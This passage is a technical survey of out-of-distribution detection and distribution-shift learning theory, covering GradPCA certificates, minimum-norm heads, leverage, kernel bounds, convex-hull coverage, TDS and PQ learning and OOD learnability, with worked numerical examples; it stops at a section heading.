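Input B from the worked example has the feature vector (−1, 0, 1) and a retained share of 0.5. The estimated variances were 4, 1 and 0.01. Suppose that the true training features lie in the plane of the first two axes, and that the third variance is an artefact of how the computer recorded them. Then *C* is 2, *L* is 1, *e* is 0.01, and the threshold is 1 − 0.02/0.99, or about 0.98. B's retained share is far below this threshold, so B is certainly outside the support.

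The threshold drops quickly as the estimate gets worse. With an error of 0.1 it is 0.78, and with an error of 0.2 it is 0.5, which B no longer meets. Once *e* reaches a third of *L*, the threshold is zero and the theorem can't certify any input.

There is also no certificate if the third variance is real, because the true covariance then has three nonzero eigenvalues. Its range is the whole three-dimensional space, so no feature vector has a part outside it. B is still ten standard deviations from the mean on the third axis. If that feature follows a normal distribution, fewer than one training input in 10²² would be so extreme. But the theorem covers only impossible features, and a normal distribution gives every region some probability.

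Sampling alone cannot explain a third variance of 0.01. If the true features all lie in the plane, so does every sample of them, and the estimated third variance is exactly zero. So either the training features vary in that third direction, or something disturbed the recorded values. In a trained network the first explanation is often the more natural, because collapse is rarely complete.

The theorem requires the true covariance to be low-rank, but Seleznova and colleagues describe GradPCA as using a low-rank approximation of a covariance that may have full rank. When the true covariance has full rank, the theorem doesn't apply, and a GradPCA flag is evidence that the input is out-of-distribution but doesn't prove it.

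A tester usually can't calculate the threshold either. Seleznova and colleagues show that the sampling error shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of training inputs, so quadrupling the data roughly halves it. But their formula contains an unspecified constant, and *L* depends on the true covariance, which is unknown. The theorem gives a reason to use the retained share as a score, but the tester still has to set the threshold using held-out inputs.

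### When the training features fill the space

A third theorem shows that this kind of test can work only if the training features span fewer dimensions than the features of all possible inputs. Otherwise every input has a retained share of 1, and the test flags nothing.

Class scores fail this condition. Training pushes the scores of a ten-class network towards ten different patterns, one per class, so the training scores fill all ten dimensions and leave no residual to measure. At the other extreme is an imaginary feature map that sends every input in the support to one vector and every other input to a perpendicular one. A test on those features would catch every foreign input. (Seleznova and colleagues give a version that sends the other inputs to zero, but a zero vector has no residual, so the example needs this small repair.)

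Last-layer features are an intermediate case. Neural collapse concentrates the training features in a few dimensions, but Seleznova and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the features of out-of-distribution inputs consistently fall outside that subspace. An attacker can also craft inputs whose hidden features imitate those of ordinary inputs. Seleznova and colleagues expect gradients to be harder to imitate because gradients have many more dimensions. This argument is plausible, but it is not part of the theorems.

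If the features span the whole space, a tester can still flag inputs by dropping the low-variance components, as most published tests do. These flags have no certificate, because some training inputs may have equally large residuals.

### What coverage gives a linear head

The theorems so far concern where an input comes from. Proving anything about whether the classifier is right requires an assumption about the correct answers. The simplest is that the correct score is a linear function of the features, *w* · *h*, for some list of true weights *w*, and that the training data contain these scores without error. A positive score means one class and a negative score the other.

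*Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (2026) explains that even perfect data determine a linear fit's weights except in directions where no training input has a component. Changing the weights in those directions doesn't affect the training scores. A common choice is the minimum-norm fit, the shortest weight vector that reproduces the training scores exactly. It puts no weight on those directions, because weight there would add length without improving the fit.

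This choice resembles what training does in practice. According to *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (2019), gradient descent on a linear model converges to the minimum-norm fit if it starts from suitable weights. Starting from zero works because each step adds only multiples of training feature vectors. A head that starts from random weights keeps those weights in the unused directions, unless another part of training shrinks them.

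Let *ŵ* be the fitted weights. The head's error on a new input follows in three steps:

1. The true and fitted weights give the same score to every training input, so their difference, *w* − *ŵ*, is perpendicular to all the training feature vectors.
2. The new feature vector is the sum of a part *p* inside the span of the training vectors and a residual *r* perpendicular to it.
3. The error is (*w* − *ŵ*) · *p* + (*w* − *ŵ*) · *r*. The first term is zero, so only the second remains.

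Since *ŵ* has no part outside the span, *w* − *ŵ* is just the part of *w* outside it, which can't be longer than *w* itself. Therefore

error ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖r‖

An input with no residual gets exactly the right score, however far it is from the training data.

Suppose the true weights in the worked example are (1, −1, 3), and an engineer fits the head using only the two components that the test keeps. Principal components are uncorrelated in the training data, so leaving out the third doesn't change the other two weights, and the fitted head is (1, −1, 0). The true weight vector has length √11, or about 3.3.

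| Input | Feature vector | Correct score | Head's score | Limit on the error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | Right |
| B | (−1, 0, 1) | 2 | −1 | 3.3 | Wrong sign |
| C | (20, 0, 0) | 20 | 20 | 0 | Right, although T² flags it |
| D, from a new class | (2, 1, 0) | None | 1 | None applies | Wrong |

B's third feature should have added 3 to its score, but the head leaves it out. The bound allows for an error this large. With a head score of −1 and a limit of 3.3, the correct score could be anything from −4.3 to 2.3, so it could be positive or negative. If B's third feature were 0.2 instead of 1, the limit would be about 0.66. The correct score would then lie between −1.66 and −0.34, so the head's negative answer would certainly be right. GradPCA's theorem can't give this kind of certificate, but it also doesn't assume a linear rule.

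The head is exactly right even on C, which lies far out along the first axis, but only because we assume that the same linear rule holds at any distance. That assumption is hard to believe for a real network.

A tester needs the length of the true weights to use the bound, but the fitted head gives only a lower limit on that length. In the example, the fitted weights have length √2, or about 1.4. A tester who used 1.4 for B would put the correct score between −2.4 and 0.4, but the correct score is 2.

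### Directions that don't matter

The bound can also be much larger than the actual error. If the true weight on the third feature were 0 instead of 3, the head would score B with no error, even though the residual would be the same.

*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives conditions under which a shift between training and deployment inputs is harmless. It assumes that the true rule and the learned rule depend only on a small subspace of the features. If the training and deployment inputs have the same distribution within the subspace that the two rules use, a learned rule that fits enough training data will have a low error rate in deployment. The inputs can differ in any way outside that subspace, even if the two distributions then have no inputs in common. When the rules use only a few individual features, the amount of training data needed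 grows only with the logarithm of the total number of features. These results limit the average error rate, not the error on a single input.

The subspace has to include the features the learned rule uses as well as those the true rule uses. Aaronson and colleagues imagine a network trained to tell cats from dogs on photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. The network could have learned to label the animals correctly when that pixel is red and swap the labels otherwise. This rule makes no errors on the training data but mislabels every photograph whose top-left pixel is yellow.

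A minimum-norm linear head on centred features can't make this mistake, because it puts no weight on directions in which the training features never varied. Its typical mistake is to ignore a direction that matters, as it does on B. A coverage test could catch either mistake, as long as the change alters the network's features.

### Noisy labels and leverage

Real labels contain noise from mistakes and chance variation. *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?* (2021) splits the minimum-norm fit into the weights from fitting the noiseless scores alone and the weights from fitting the noise alone. The first part causes error only through the residual, as before, but the second can cause error on any input, even one with no residual.

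How much it errs depends on the input's leverage, a measure of how far the input lies from the bulk of the training features. If the features have mean zero and the noise in each training score is independent with variance σ², a least-squares head fitted to *N* inputs has

variance of the predicted score = σ² × leverage

leverage = squared Mahalanobis distance / N

The distance includes only the components the head uses. For a head fitted on the kept components, the squared distance is T², so a T² test is a test of leverage.

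Suppose there are 100 training inputs and σ² is 1. A has a T² of 2, so noise moves its predicted score by about 0.14, which can hardly change the sign of a score of 1. C has a T² of 100, so noise moves its predicted score by about 1, and the sign is safe only because C's correct score is 20.

An input at (11, 10, 0) has no residual, and its correct score is 1, the same as A's. But its T² is about 130, so noise moves its predicted score by about 1.1. If the noise is normally distributed, the head will get the sign wrong for about 19% of possible training sets. Lying in the span of the training features therefore doesn't guarantee a reliable prediction, which is the mathematical reason to run a T² test alongside a residual test.

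Leverage also changes the conclusion about B. If the third variance of 0.01 is real, a head fitted on all three features can learn the third weight, though imprecisely. With 100 training inputs, B's leverage is about 1 and its predicted score is 2, give or take 1, so the head gets the sign right for about 98% of training sets, while the head that dropped the third component always gets it wrong. Dropping a low-variance component removes noise but adds a systematic error, whose size depends on a true weight that the engineer doesn't know.

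When there are more features than training inputs, low leverage can be misleading. *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* finds that the unavoidable error from fitting noise is then proportional to σ² × *N*/*d*, where *N* is the number of training inputs and *d* is the number of features. With 1,000 inputs and 100,000 features, *N*/*d* is 1%. If the variance is spread evenly over all the features, only about 1% of a new feature vector's squared length lies in the span of the training vectors, so the fitted noise has little effect on the prediction. But the head has learned nothing about the other 99%, which is the residual. In one of the paper's examples, as the number of features grew, the test error approached that of a model that always predicts zero.

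### What the error bound assumes

The features must preserve the information that determines the label. If they don't, the head can be wrong even when the residual is zero and the leverage is low, as it is on D, which has the same features as A. This doesn't violate the bound, because the bound refers to a correct score and D doesn't have one.

The same linear rule must also hold in deployment. Suppose one feature responds to markings left by a particular scanner, which the training hospital used mainly for its sickest patients. At another hospital, the markings may be unrelated to illness or more common among healthier patients. If the true weights there were (−1, −1, 3), A's correct score would be −3. The head would still give it 1, and every coverage score would stay the same.

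Finally, leverage must be low compared with how decisive the score is. A tester can compute leverage from the features alone, but checking the other two assumptions requires labelled inputs from deployment or outside knowledge of how the labels are determined.

Classifiers are trained on class labels, not scores. A head that starts from zero still gets no weight outside the span of the training features, because its updates are multiples of training feature vectors. But its scores inside the span need not match any true score, so even the noiseless bound is only a model of what a real classifier does.

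### The same bound for curved rules

Kernel methods extend the argument to rules that aren't linear. They replace the dot product with another measure of similarity, such as the one in CoRP, which fades with distance. Each function that a kernel can express has a norm, which plays the role of the length of the weights and is larger for rougher functions. A Gaussian process, a probability model for unknown functions, provides a posterior standard deviation for each input, which is how uncertain the function's value remains after seeing the training data. *A probabilistic Taylor expansion with Gaussian processes* (2021) states the resulting bound for noiseless data:

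error ≤ norm of the true function × posterior standard deviation

With the ordinary dot product as the kernel, the posterior standard deviation equals the residual length, and the bound reduces to the earlier one. *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) gives a tighter version that uses the norm of the difference between the true function and the fitted one. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) shows that the posterior standard deviation equals the largest possible error for any function of norm 1 or less, so the bound can't be improved without knowing more about the function.

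With a kernel that decays with distance, C has a large posterior standard deviation because no training input is near it. The guarantee for C assumed a linear rule, so it no longer holds.

The unknown norm is a problem here too. *Deterministic error bounds for kernel-based learning techniques under bounded noise* (2020) assumes that an upper limit on it is available. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) points out that the fitted function's norm is only a lower limit, and develops a way to estimate an upper one. A smoother kernel can give smaller posterior standard deviations, but *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* warns that it also raises the risk that the true function is rougher than the kernel assumes, in which case those standard deviations may be misleading.

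### Inside the convex hull

Another way to define coverage is by the convex hull of the training features, the set of all their weighted averages with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. For points on a plane, this is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. People often assume that a model is reliable inside the hull, where it interpolates, and unreliable outside it, where it extrapolates.

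For a linear head, the intuition has some support. A point in the hull is in the span of the training features, so it has no residual. Its leverage can't exceed the highest leverage of any training input, because a weighted average of points never has more leverage than the highest-leverage point among them. But a tester can compute the residual and the leverage directly, without checking whether the point is in the hull.

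In practice, hardly any new input is in the hull. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, quote a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988 about points drawn uniformly from a ball in *d* dimensions. If there are fewer than 2^(d/2)/*d* points, the chance that a new one falls in their hull goes to zero as *d* grows. The formula gives about 67 million points for 64 dimensions and about 11 trillion for 100. The theorem describes a limit, so these figures are only a guide, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. A subspace needs far fewer points, since nine linearly independent training vectors determine a nine-dimensional subspace.

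Balestriero and colleagues then measured how often real test images fall in the hull. In pixel space, the share fell exponentially as they used more of each image's pixels. They repeated the measurement on the 512 features of a network trained on ImageNet, using random selections of 10, 20 and 30 features:

| Test images | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95% | 52% | 14% |
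| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Adding features can move a point out of the hull but never into it, so the shares of points inside the hull cannot be higher when all 512 features are used.

Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, used all the features of a network trained on CIFAR-10. Every test image lay outside the training set's convex hull in pixel space, in the 4,096 features of one layer, and in the 64 features of the final layer. But the images weren't far from the hull. In pixel space, the farthest was about 3,500 units away, less than the average distance of 4,838 units between two training images.

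Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks classify more than nine in ten of these ID images correctly, but a coverage test that accepted only inputs inside the hull would flag nearly all of them. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that hull membership, in pixels or in features, is a poor indicator of how well a model performs on new data.

In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) accepts the geometry but argues that the hull was computed in the wrong space. If the features follow a curve, a new point on the curve between two training points is outside their hull. Bonnasse-Gahot used autoencoders to compress the 128 last-layer features of small digit and CIFAR-10 networks to eight numbers, and sometimes four, while preserving the networks' accuracy. Nearly all the test images fell inside the hull in those compressed spaces.

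This result supports the word "interpolation", but it doesn't make hull membership a good test of correctness. With each image represented by 16 numbers, about half the test images were inside the hull, so Bonnasse-Gahot could compare the two groups. Distance to the nearest training input was a much better predictor of whether the network was right than hull membership. Images outside the hull but close to a training image were likely to be classified correctly, and images inside it but far from any training image were more error-prone. The pattern held across most of the networks, with exceptions among the weakest ones on CIFAR-10.

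Hull membership is somewhat more informative for tabular data. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, trained three standard kinds of classifier on 109 datasets and compared their F1 scores, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, inside and outside the hull. Logistic regression scored 0.82 inside and 0.78 outside, a support vector machine 0.85 and 0.76, and a random forest 0.88 and 0.82. All three did better inside the hull, but none was close to perfect there. Barbiero and colleagues also note that a point inside the hull can still be in a region with few training points.

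## What can be proved about a whole set of deployment inputs

The certificates for single inputs depend on quantities that a tester rarely knows, such as the length of the true weights. With a large set of deployment inputs, the tester can use the set's averages to detect shifts that no single input shows. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) uses such averages to bound the error rate on a deployment set without using its labels.

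### Accepting or rejecting the set

In testable learning with distribution shift, or TDS learning, an algorithm receives labelled training inputs and unlabelled deployment inputs. It either rejects the whole deployment set or accepts it and outputs a classifier. In the simplest version, one unknown rule from a known family, such as the linear classifiers, determines the correct labels in both sets. The algorithm must satisfy two conditions with high probability:

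- **Soundness:** if it accepts, its classifier is wrong on at most a chosen share *ε* of the deployment distribution.
- **Completeness:** if the deployment inputs come from the training distribution, it accepts.

Either condition is trivial to meet alone, since an algorithm that always rejects is sound and one that always accepts is complete. Together they give the strongest guarantee of correct classification that a test on unlabelled inputs can provide. The guarantee applies to the error rate itself, however the deployment inputs have shifted. It does require an assumption about the training inputs, for example that they follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution.

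The algorithm has to look for the particular differences between the two distributions that could make a classifier from the family fail. Checking that the distributions are equal would take a number of samples exponential in the number of features, and the algorithm can't validate its classifier on held-out examples because those come from the training distribution.

### Matching moments

A moment is the average of a product of features, such as the average of *h*₁ or of *h*₁ × *h*₂. Moment matching compares the moments of the deployment set with those of the training distribution. If they match, any two polynomials of low enough degree have the same average squared difference on both, because the squared difference of two polynomials is itself a polynomial, and the average of a polynomial depends only on moments.

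The simplest case is a pair of linear scores. Let *v* be the difference between their weights and *c* the difference between their constants. Then

average squared difference = vᵀSv + (v · μ + c)²

where *μ* is the mean of the features and S their covariance matrix. These are the same quantities that principal component analysis uses. If the deployment set has the same *μ* and S as the training data, every pair of linear scores disagrees equally in both sets. That includes the pair made up of the fitted head and the unknown true rule, provided the true rule is linear.

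In the worked example, the true weights are (1, −1, 3), the head's weights are (1, −1, 0), and the third feature has a variance of 0.01. The head's average squared error on the training data is 9 × 0.01, or 0.09. It is the same on any deployment set with the same means and covariances, so the root-mean-square error there is 0.3. If the third feature's variance were 1 in deployment, the average squared error would be 9, and comparing the covariances would reveal the change.

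The guarantee covers the average, not each input. In a deployment set of 1,000, the third feature could be 1 or −1 on ten inputs and zero on the rest. The variance would still be 0.01, but the head's score would be off by 3 on each of the ten, as it was on input B.

For classifiers that give yes/no answers, low disagreement on training data does not guarantee low disagreement on deployment data with the same means and covariances. Suppose a single feature has mean 0 and variance 1, the true rule answers "yes" above 0.9, and the learned rule answers "yes" above 1.1. On normally distributed training data, the two rules disagree on about 5% of inputs. A deployment set with half its inputs at −1 and half at 1 has the same mean and variance, but the rules disagree on half of it, even though their underlying scores differ by only 0.2 on every input. This shift can be detected from the fourth moment,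 which is 3 for the normal distribution and 1 for the deployment set.

Klivans and colleagues therefore approximate the yes/no rule by polynomials of a higher degree *k*. If *f* is the true rule, with values 1 and −1, they need two polynomials that sandwich it:

p(down) ≤ f ≤ p(up) for every possible input

The average squared gap between the two must be small on the training distribution. The algorithm checks all moments up to degree 2*k*, rejects if any is too far off, and otherwise fits a degree-*k* polynomial *p* to the training labels. It classifies by the sign of *p*. The proof takes three steps:

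1. On the training data, *p* is close to *f*, and *f* lies in the narrow gap between the sandwiching polynomials, so *p* is close to both of them.
2. The moments match, so *p* is also close to both polynomials on the deployment set, and the gap between them is still narrow.
3. Since *f* lies in the gap on every possible input, *p* is close to *f* on the deployment set too.

A wrong sign means that *p* and *f* differ by at least 1, so if their average squared difference is 0.02, at most 2% of the answers are wrong. The sandwiching polynomials must exist, but the algorithm doesn't need to find them.

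The number of moments grows quickly with the degree. With 512 features, there are about 132,000 moments up to degree two (the means, variances and covariances) and about 2.9 billion up to degree four.

### Counting disputed inputs

The other mechanism counts the deployment inputs whose labels the training data don't determine. Several classifiers usually fit the training data almost equally well, and the disagreement region is the set of inputs on which they don't all give the same answer. The algorithm rejects the deployment set if too many of its inputs lie in this region. If only 1% do, any of the well-fitting classifiers is wrong on at most 1% of the inputs, because the true rule is one of those classifiers.

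Suppose there are two features, the training inputs form a round cloud, and the true boundary is a straight line through the centre. The training data narrow the line's direction to a range of 2°. The possible lines sweep out two opposite wedges, which together cover 4° of the full 360° and contain about 1.1% of the training inputs.

This test and a coverage test can give opposite results. A deployment set far outside the cloud but well away from the wedges passes this test, even though a T² test would flag every input. If a set contains only ordinary-looking inputs that lie in the wedges, a coverage test would accept them all, but the set fails this test.

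The method fails for rules that give almost every input the same label. If a defect is so rare that no training input has it, the training data contain little information about the direction in which defective inputs lie. With *d* Gaussian features, the disagreement region can then contain a fixed share of ordinary inputs, even when the number of training examples is exponential in *d*. Klivans and colleagues handle this case by combining the two mechanisms. If the training sample contains both labels, their algorithm locates the boundary precisely and counts the inputs in the disagreement region. If the sample contains only one label, the algorithm checks enough moments of the deployment set to rule out many extreme inputs, then assigns that label to every input.

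### Running times and hard cases

The cost depends on the family of classifiers and on the training distribution. Klivans and colleagues prove these running times, where *d* is the number of features and a halfspace is a yes/no classifier with a flat boundary:

| Family | Training inputs | Labels | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces through the origin | Log-concave (a broad single-peaked family), equal variance in every direction | Any | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
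| All halfspaces | Gaussian | Both sets follow one halfspace | d^O(log 1/ε) |
| All halfspaces | Gaussian, or random ±1 values | Any | d^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Intersections of ℓ halfspaces | Gaussian, or random ±1 values | Any | d^Õ(ℓ⁶/ε²) |
| Decision trees of size s | Random ±1 values | Any | d^O(log(s/ε)) |

O and Õ omit constants, and Õ also omits smaller factors. Ignoring those, 512 features and an allowed error of 10% give about 1.7 million steps for the second row of the table and about 10²⁷¹ for the third. So "efficient" here often means only that the running time is not exponential in the number of features.

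Some families have no efficient TDS algorithm. Two examples are the monotone functions, in which switching a feature from −1 to 1 never changes a "yes" to a "no", and the convex sets, in which the inputs labelled "yes" form a region without dents or holes. For both, any TDS algorithm needs at least 2^(0.04d) training inputs or as many deployment inputs, once *d* is large enough. For 1,000 features, this is about a trillion. Learning these families without shift is much faster, with running times of roughly 2^√d. The added difficulty comes entirely from having to certify performance on a different distribution.

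The results are better if the boundary depends on only a few directions in feature space. *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2026) constructs sandwiching polynomials of degree about *k*⁵ for convex sets that depend on *k* directions. It also reduces the degree for any function of *k* halfspaces from exponential in *k* to about *k*⁵. A ten-class network with fully collapsed features has nine such directions, so the degree would be about 9⁵ = 59,049, which is still far too high for practical moment matching.

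### When the labelling rule changes

So far one rule has produced the labels in both sets. When no classifier in the family fits both perfectly, the guarantee has to include the best joint error:

λ = the smallest possible value of (training error + deployment error) for one classifier in the family

If the classifier with the lowest total error across two hospitals is wrong on 1% of scans at the training hospital and 4% at the other, *λ* is 5%. The general moment-matching theorem then limits the deployment error to 32*λ* + *ε*, or 160% plus *ε*, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Later algorithms achieve a limit of *λ* + *ε* plus the lowest training error in the family of classifiers. That error is at most 1% here, so the limit is at most 6% plus *ε*.

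No algorithm can avoid a term proportional to *λ* in its error bound. Klivans and colleagues prove this by comparing two situations with the same training data and the same unlabelled deployment inputs, drawn from the training distribution. The deployment labels follow the training rule in the first situation, where *λ* is 0, and are all reversed in the second, where *λ* is 1. By completeness, the algorithm must accept in the first situation. It can't distinguish the second from the first, so it accepts there too and gets almost every label wrong.

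New classes also raise *λ*. If 10% of the deployment inputs belong to no training class, every classifier is wrong on all of them, so *λ* is at least 10%. The deployment set may still pass, because replacing A with D, the new-class input with the same features, would not change any moment of those features.

Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, points out that *λ* generally can't be estimated without deployment labels. The aim is then to make everything else in the bound measurable. Stavropoulos compares the learned classifier with every other classifier in the family and requires that

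disagreement on deployment inputs ≤ the other classifier's training error + ε

Both sides depend only on data the algorithm has. The condition implies a deployment error of at most *λ* + *ε*, without the separate term for training error. For halfspaces with Gaussian training inputs, Stavropoulos proves that a broad class of algorithms, including most methods based on gradients or moments, needs time of at least about *d*^(1/ε), up to a constant in the exponent, to achieve this stronger guarantee.

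### Mild shift and single rejections

Moment matching can easily reject a whole deployment set because of a few strange inputs. If a feature has variance 1, a single input 100 standard deviations out in a set of 1,000 adds about 10 to the variance. Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, relax the test so that it accepts if the shift affects at most a share of inputs comparable to *ε*. Instead of requiring the moments to match, they let the average square of each polynomial of the chosen degree be smaller on the deployment set than in training, but not many times larger.

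Their algorithm first removes outliers by finding a polynomial whose average square is far too large on the deployment set, discarding the inputs on which that polynomial is extreme, and repeating. With linear polynomials, this resembles a coverage test whose directions depend on the deployment set. Suppose 5% of the deployment inputs have a third feature of 1 or −1, like B, and the rest are ordinary. That feature's variance is then about 0.06, six times the training value. Discarding inputs more than five training standard deviations from the mean removes all the B-like inputs, and fewer than one in a million Gaussian training inputs would exceed that limit.

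The same procedure also tests single inputs in PQ learning, a framework that Goldwasser and colleagues introduced in 2020. A PQ algorithm outputs a classifier and a selector, which accepts or rejects each input. At most a share *ε* of deployment inputs may be both accepted and misclassified, and the selector may reject at most a share *ε* of training inputs. A coverage test is also a selector, but it has no accuracy guarantee.

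The guarantee limits the share of all deployment inputs that are accepted and wrong. The error rate among accepted inputs can be much higher. If *ε* is 1% and the selector accepts only 2% of the deployment inputs, half of the accepted ones could be wrong. The share of rejected inputs is also bounded. If 10% of the deployment inputs are foreign and the rest come from the training distribution, the selector rejects at most 10% plus *ε*.

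Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that PQ learning and TDS learning are equally hard, up to a polynomial factor, when the training distribution can be anything, even though PQ learning has to decide about each input. When a TDS algorithm rejects, it has detected a difference between training and deployment inputs. Their method turns that difference into a weak test on single inputs and repeats the process to divide the input space into regions. In some regions the TDS algorithm accepts, and its classifier can be used. The other regions contain almost only deployment inputs, and the selector rejects any input that falls in them.

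Because of this equivalence, a known hardness result also applies to TDS learning. Without assumptions on the training distribution, an efficient TDS algorithm for halfspaces would solve a learning problem long believed intractable. Such an algorithm therefore probably needs some assumption, such as Gaussian inputs. One alternative is to let the algorithm request labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the deployment set. Klivans, Patel and colleagues use such queries to obtain an efficient PQ algorithm for halfspaces under any training distribution.

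### Filtering with the classifier's answers

Goel and colleagues remove outliers using only the inputs. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) also uses the learned classifier's predictions. Its filter separates the inputs that the classifier labels "yes" from those it labels "no". In each group, it searches for a polynomial that is much larger on deployment inputs than on training inputs, and discards the inputs responsible.

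The filter must allow for changes in how common each class is. Suppose a feature is spread evenly from −1 to 1 in training and from 0 to 1 in deployment, and the classifier outputs "yes" above 0. Every deployment input falls within the training range, so a selector that rejects few training inputs must accept nearly all deployment inputs. But the share of "yes" outputs has risen from half to all, so a test that required equal averages would fail. Iterative Chow filtering only requires deployment averages to stay below a fixed multiple of the training averages.

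With this change, only the average gap between the sandwiching polynomials has to be small, not the average squared gap. This condition is much weaker for some families, such as rules that list alternative conditions ("A and B, or C and not D"). For a rule with *s* alternatives and random ±1 inputs, the running time falls from about *d*^√s to *d*^O(log² s), for a constant error and rejection rate.

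The error bound also shows the cost of rejecting few training inputs. If *η* is the allowed rejection rate on training inputs, the share of deployment inputs accepted and misclassified is at most

λ(test) + (λ(train) + lowest training error) / η + ε

Here *λ*(train) and *λ*(test) are the training and deployment parts of *λ*. Suppose *λ*(test) is 1%, and *λ*(train) and the lowest training error are both 0.1%. The bound is then 5% plus *ε* at a rejection rate of 5%, and rises to 21% plus *ε* at a rejection rate of 1%. Some trade-off is unavoidable, since Goldwasser and colleagues had found simple cases in which either the error or the rejection rate must be at least proportional to the square root of *λ*(train).

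### Networks that predict numbers

The results above are about yes/no classifiers, most of them simple. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends TDS learning to neural networks that output a number. The networks must be Lipschitz, which means that the output can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Because such outputs don't jump at a boundary, the training inputs can satisfy weaker conditions. Extreme values must be rare, but the inputs don't have to be Gaussian.

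Chandrasekaran and colleagues build a short list of features from the training and deployment samples together. Each feature measures similarity to one of the sampled inputs, and the algorithm compares the covariance matrices of the two sets on these features. The natural test would instead expand each input into a long list of polynomial features and compare covariances there, but they note that this is efficient only for linear features, because the matrices for higher-degree features are too large.

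For networks with one hidden layer of smooth S-shaped units, the running time is polynomial in every quantity if the training inputs are bounded and polynomials of those inputs are not dominated by rare extreme values. For deeper networks with general Lipschitz units, the running time grows at least exponentially in 1/*ε*, and the exponent doubles with each added layer. The deployment labels must also satisfy a mild limit on extreme values, because a single enormous label that the algorithm has no access to could make the average squared error arbitrarily large.

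The algorithm fits its own predictor by a form of polynomial regression, and the guarantee covers only that predictor, not a network already trained by gradient descent. An engineer could replace such a network's head with a predictor fitted by TDS learning on the last-layer features, but the assumptions would then have to hold for those features.

### Covering only part of the features

Full coverage is unnecessary if the true rule has a helpful structure. The sparsity theorem of Aaronson and colleagues requires overlap only on the features that the true rule and the learned rule use. A version for partial overlap replaces equal distributions with a ratio *r*. Any group of inputs, defined by those features, that makes up at least a share *ε* of deployment must be at least *r* times as common in training. The deployment error is then at most

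(lowest training error + λ) / r + ε

where both quantities refer to the family of sparse rules. If one type of patient makes up 10% of deployment scans but only 2% of training scans, *r* is at most 0.2 and the bound is at least five times what it would be with equal distributions. A residual test on all the features is stricter, because it can also flag changes in features that neither rule uses.

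A tester can look up which features the learned rule uses, but usually doesn't know which ones the true rule uses. Overlap on the learned rule's features alone is not enough, because that rule may omit a feature the true rule uses, as the head did on B.

Another useful structure is an additive rule, whose score is the sum of separate functions of each feature. Dong and Ma study how such rules extrapolate in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains* (2022). Suppose the correct score is 3 for a front view by day, 1 for a side view by day and 2 for a front view at night. Changing from front to side lowers the score by 2 in any light, so a side view at night must score 0, even if the training set contains no such views. For an additive rule, new combinations of familiar values can therefore be safe even when a residual test flags them.

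The training data must still vary enough to separate the features' contributions. In the cigar-shaped cloud, adding the first feature minus the second to the score hardly changes it for any training input, but raises it by 4 at (2, −2). The residual test therefore correctly flags that input, even under an additive rule.

Additivity also excludes interactions, such as a marking that means different things by day and at night. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) calls extrapolation to new combinations straightforward for additive models, and proposes a model that allows some interactions, provided the interacting part satisfies monotonicity conditions.

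### Learning to recognise foreign inputs

TDS learning only has to reject a deployment set on which its classifier might fail, whereas OOD detection aims to recognise every OOD input without having seen any in training. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) ask when an algorithm can learn to do this from ID data alone. They count it as learning if the algorithm's performance approaches the best possible as the data grow, for every pair of ID and OOD distributions under consideration.

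If the two distributions may overlap, no algorithm can do this in general, because the best treatment of an input in the overlap depends on how common it is among OOD inputs, which cannot be determined from ID data. Fang, Li and colleagues prove that when the distributions do not overlap, learning is possible for detectors based on fully connected networks if and only if there are finitely many possible inputs. Digital images meet this condition, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so there are far too many possible images for finiteness alone to be useful in practice.

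Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthen the negative result and then look for assumptions that avoid it. Assuming that the ID and OOD distributions don't overlap is still not enough for learnability, even if the algorithm can take as many samples as each case requires. Any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many ID distributions, and an input right next to a training input could be OOD. They then consider a cautious algorithm that accepts an input only if it is ID under every possibility consistent with the sample.

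If ID and OOD inputs are at least a known distance apart, the cautious algorithm is a nearest-neighbour test that accepts everything within that distance of a training input. Learning then succeeds. If the ID region also has a limited diameter, one sample size is enough for all cases. If the ID region is convex and the ID distribution has a density, the cautious algorithm accepts the convex hull of the training inputs. Learning also succeeds under these conditions, but no fixed sample size is enough for every case, which is consistent with the finding that new images almost never fall inside the hull. Smooth densities also make learning possible. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data and benchmarks have properties like these.

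### Whether trained features meet the assumptions

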